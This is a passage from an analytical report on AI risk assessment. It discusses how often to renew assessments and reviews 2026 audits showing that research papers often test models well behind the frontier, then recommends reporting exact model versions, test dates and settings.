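Expert estimates take longer. Repeating Murray and colleagues' eight-week ransomware exercise every four months would cost only about $30,000 a year, but it would occupy the experts for 24 weeks of the year. Reviewing internal evidence takes even longer. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. At an 89-day doubling time, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in that period.

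The tests also need renewing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch began tracking 13 more benchmarks in a single update, seven of which feed into the ECI. Harder tests keep a series useful, but changing them too often makes it hard to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the tests. AISI keeps its small token budget partly to avoid this problem.

Assessing more often can also make each assessment worse. A team that must publish every two months has less time to investigate a surprising result or ask outsiders to check it, and readers may mistake ordinary variation in scores for a change in risk.

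It makes more sense to renew different parts of an assessment on different schedules. Testers can run a short set of benchmarks on every major release and substantial update. Analysts can use the results to select the existing risk estimate for the model's level of capability, and ask experts again when a model passes the highest level the estimates cover or reaches one where the estimated risk rises sharply. A full review every six months would cover defences, access and criminal use, which can change without a new model. This schedule would save much expert time, but it could miss a sudden rise in risk at a level where the original experts had expected none.

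## Audits of how old the tested models are in published research

An assessor can review a report every six months and still rely on published studies of much older models. Three audits from 2026 measured how far the models in research papers trail the newest ones. The audits cover ordinary uses of AI such as medicine, law and education, but risk assessments draw on research with similar delays.

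### How *Frontier Lag* measured the gap

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the broadest of the three audits, searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. The search used terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude", and found 112,303 papers. The audit then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to select papers from their titles and abstracts. This left 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The audit was first published in May 2026 and revised in September.

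Each model's rank depended on its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a paper tested several models, only the highest-scoring one counted. The frontier was the highest-scoring model available to the public at the time of evaluation, and the gap was the difference between its score and that of the paper's best model.

Most papers don't say when the evaluation took place. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it happened 180 days before publication, or on the day the tested model came out if that was later. For a paper published on 1 December 2025, they would normally compare the tested model with the best one available on 4 June. Models released after that date would not count against the paper.

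### A median gap of 10.45 points

The median gap between the tested model and the frontier model was 10.45 index points among the 12,668 papers whose model had a score. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers tested the frontier model.

If the frontier rises 15 points a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the period since April 2024, the 10.45-point gap is roughly eight months of progress (10.45 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 8.4). Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure the gap in months, but they estimated growth over their study period at about 12.5 points a year, which would make the gap ten months.

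The result depends heavily on the assumed test date:

| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

Assuming a longer delay between testing and publication shrinks the gap, because the paper's model is then compared with an older and weaker frontier. Among the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and had a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months by the same arithmetic. This may be because testing usually happens closer to a year before publication than to six months. But researchers who report their dates may also choose newer models, and papers that give a date differ in other ways, such as field. In medicine, 28% of full texts gave one, compared with 5% in coding.

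The first row of the table is the most useful for someone reading a paper on the day it appears. It captures nearly all of the gap between the tested model and the current frontier, whether the gap comes from testing an old model or from slow journal publication. In April 2026, the average model in newly published papers was about 22 points behind the frontier, up from fewer than eight points three years earlier.

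Gringras and Salahshoor could extract usable date information from 4,757 full texts, and only 18.4% of those gave an explicit evaluation date. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a category. For instance, a paper might test GPT-4o mini without any tools and conclude that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

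Vague model names also affect the audit's results. It counts 810 papers from 2025 as having tested GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 174 named such a model. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead used the publication date to guess which version "ChatGPT" meant, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

Two people checked a sample of the audit's papers by hand and agreed on a paper's main model in only 72% of cases. The audit's plan required a pause at that point, but the work continued. Under two other rules for choosing among the models listed in a paper, the median gap was 10.45 and 14.01 points. The disagreement over main models therefore probably did not create the gap, though the gap's exact size is much less certain than its existence.

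### Forty studies, dated in days

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the number of days from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's first appearance. The audit covers 40 studies that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026: 25 journal articles, 14 preprints (papers posted before peer review) and one report from OpenAI.

The median model age was 281 days (about nine months), with a range of 11 to 939 days. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one model already had a successor from the same developer and family by the time the study appeared. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor.

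The oldest model was GPT-4, which Zubaer and colleagues compared with human examiners at ranking exam answers. They ran the main tests in 2023, and the article appeared in October 2025. Recent preprints can also test old models. On 15 July 2026, Uçar and colleagues posted a preprint about generating exam questions in which the newest model was 722 days old. Colbran and colleagues studied what students thought of a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was 758 days old when the article appeared. They used GPT-5 to polish the article's wording but didn't test it with the students.

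Model age and the index gap can lead to different conclusions about how outdated a study is. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year, so a paper that tested it in January 2024 used a model that was ten months old but still at the frontier. Iacono's measure can also make a study seem more current than it is, because one new model makes the whole study count as recent even if most of the tests used older ones.

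Forty studies are too few to show how common any of this is, especially since Iacono picked them by hand to cover a wide range of topics. Iacono followed no fixed search procedure, and no second person checked the coding. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped to find the studies, compare dates, do the calculations and write the paper, which took two days in total. Iacono checked the sources and published the data for every study, but acknowledges that criticism from the same AI is not independent validation.

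Readers can use the published data to find mistakes in the audit. Iacono lists the exact version of GPT-4o used by Gholami and colleagues as 533 days old, which puts its release on 1 May 2024, but elsewhere the audit gives GPT-4o's release date as 13 May. The version label, "2024-05-01-preview", probably refers to Microsoft's interface for reaching the model. Correcting this would leave the median age unchanged but reduce the number of studies counted as naming an exact model version from seven to six.

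### Slow research or old choices?

Models in Iacono's journal articles had a median age of 395 days, compared with 56 days in the preprints. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) argue in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that the choice of model matters more than peer review, the obvious explanation.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Over that period, the average time from a model's release to the paper's publication rose from about four months to 18. Randomised trials tested especially old models, with a median age of 21 months. But 62% of these trials used a model family with no new releases since the end of 2023, mostly GPT-3.5 or unspecified versions of ChatGPT. Among papers on families still receiving releases, the models in randomised trials were no older than those in other studies. They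 conclude that trials could be much more current if researchers chose newer models.

The audit's method can't fully support that conclusion. If a paper names GPT-4, the audit treats it as having used the latest GPT-4 release available when the paper came out. A slow trial that used the first GPT-4 therefore looks almost as current as a quick one that used the latest. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new but took two years to publish counts as having chosen a discontinued model. Slow research could produce both results. Also, only 22 of the trials named a family that was still receiving releases. Researchers can still reduce the delay by choosing the newest suitable model just before a trial begins, but the audit doesn't show how much time this would save.

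### How an old result becomes current evidence

As the earlier biological risk example showed, later authors can drop a finding's date when they cite it. This happens more easily when an abstract refers to "language models" in general, because even an accurate citation then leaves out the model and the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't trace citations, so their audit can't show how often this happens.

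Reviews can also give old models too much weight because researchers have had longer to study them. In an invented example, nine studies of an older model find that it completes 10% of a set of tasks, while one study of a new model finds 40%. The simple average of the ten studies is 13%, and an assessor who used that as the current success rate would greatly underestimate the new model.

For deliberate misuse, old evidence usually makes the estimated risk too low, because newer models can generally help an attacker more. It can also exaggerate how much risk the next model adds, because an assessor who relied on old studies showing no effect might mistake the no-AI baseline for today's risk. In the earlier invented example of cyber damage, the successor would then appear to multiply today's damage by 3.2 instead of 1.75.

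The bias can go the other way for accidents. If newer models make fewer mistakes when giving medical advice, a study of an older model will overestimate the harm per conversation. Total harm could still rise if people ask for advice more often.

Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference. The estimated gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. So the audit gives no reason to dismiss negative findings in general as the product of old models. But it compares papers on different tasks, and only repeating a particular study with a newer model can show whether its negative result would hold.

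### Good reasons to test an older model

Researchers may choose an older model because it is cheaper, because they want to compare their results with earlier work, or because they want to study what people use. A hospital that has installed GPT-4o, for example, needs to know how GPT-4o performs, even if better models exist.

Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare each paper with the best reasonably priced model of its time, as well as with the overall frontier. They never ran this analysis because they didn't have the historical prices. Their main result therefore doesn't distinguish between a sensible choice of an affordable model and a careless choice of an outdated one.

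The argument from common use is weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to use the models most people use. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were only four to six months behind the frontier on average. The 22-point gap in papers published that April corresponds to about 18 months of progress at 15 points a year, so many of those papers probably tested models weaker than ones anybody could download.

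Researchers who want their results to be reproducible have a reason to use a model that will remain available, and an old model may not. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, on 17 August 2026, its authors could no longer query ten of the 15 models named in their study. Researchers can avoid this problem with an open model of any age by storing its weights.

Some findings also hold when the model changes. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares how different language models measure features of company calls, such as evasive language. It repeated part of the analysis with newer models from OpenAI and Google, and their scores for evasive language still had almost no correlation with a traditional measure (0.06 and 0.11). By contrast, *CARE-MH* (2026), which repeated earlier mental-health benchmarks, found that several results changed greatly when newer or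 substitute models replaced the original ones, although most results changed by less than 0.05.

### Judging whether a claim is still current

Iacono therefore separates the age of a model from "claim currency", meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. The framework distinguishes four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | How soon it may go out of date |
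|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | AI can't pass a certain exam | Quickly, after a major new model |
| Behaviour of a product | How often a chatbot refuses requests | When the product, its tools or its rules change |
| Error patterns and their causes | Which kinds of mistake a model makes | Varies, since a pattern can outlast a rise in scores |
| Effects on people and institutions | Whether students trust a chatbot | Often more slowly |

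The framework is useful because it lets an assessor keep part of an old study. Colbran and colleagues' findings about student attitudes may still be informative even if their chatbot's answers are not. But Iacono hasn't tested whether different readers would classify claims in the same way, and some studies belong in more than one row. Assessors should treat the result of an uplift trial, for example, as a capability claim. The trial measures an effect on people, which suggests the result will stay valid for a long time, but the effect depends directly on what the model can do.

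For important claims that may go out of date quickly, Iacono suggests repeating a small part of the study with a newer model. Researchers would choose the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as the hardest ones or those near a pass mark. This takes much less work than repeating everything, but a test of only the hardest cases can miss new mistakes on easier ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that a newer Gemini model was more accurate overall than its predecessor but failed on 5.7% of the items the older one had judged correctly. The sample should therefore include some cases that the old model handled well.

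### What papers should report

The audits support adding four details to any paper that tests an AI model, starting with the model's exact version. "ChatGPT" doesn't identify a model, because OpenAI has changed the model behind that name many times. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the system, although they searched only titles and abstracts.

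Papers should also give the dates of the tests. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, with three items that journals would require before considering a paper. The test date is not among them, but a separate specification for the checklist makes it compulsory, which is the better rule. Without test dates, Gringras and Salahshoor's own estimate of the median gap ranges from 3.83 to 14.84 points.

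The settings used in a test can change a score as much as a new model does. Only 21.2% of the full texts that tested a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools reported whether it had access to them. Papers should report both, along with the prompts, the computing budget and the number of attempts.

A paper's conclusion should cover only what the researchers tested. They could write, for example, "The August 2025 version of GPT-5, tested in September 2025 with reasoning on and no web access, answered 68% of the questions correctly." The broader claim that "language models answer 68% of the questions correctly" will soon mislead readers.
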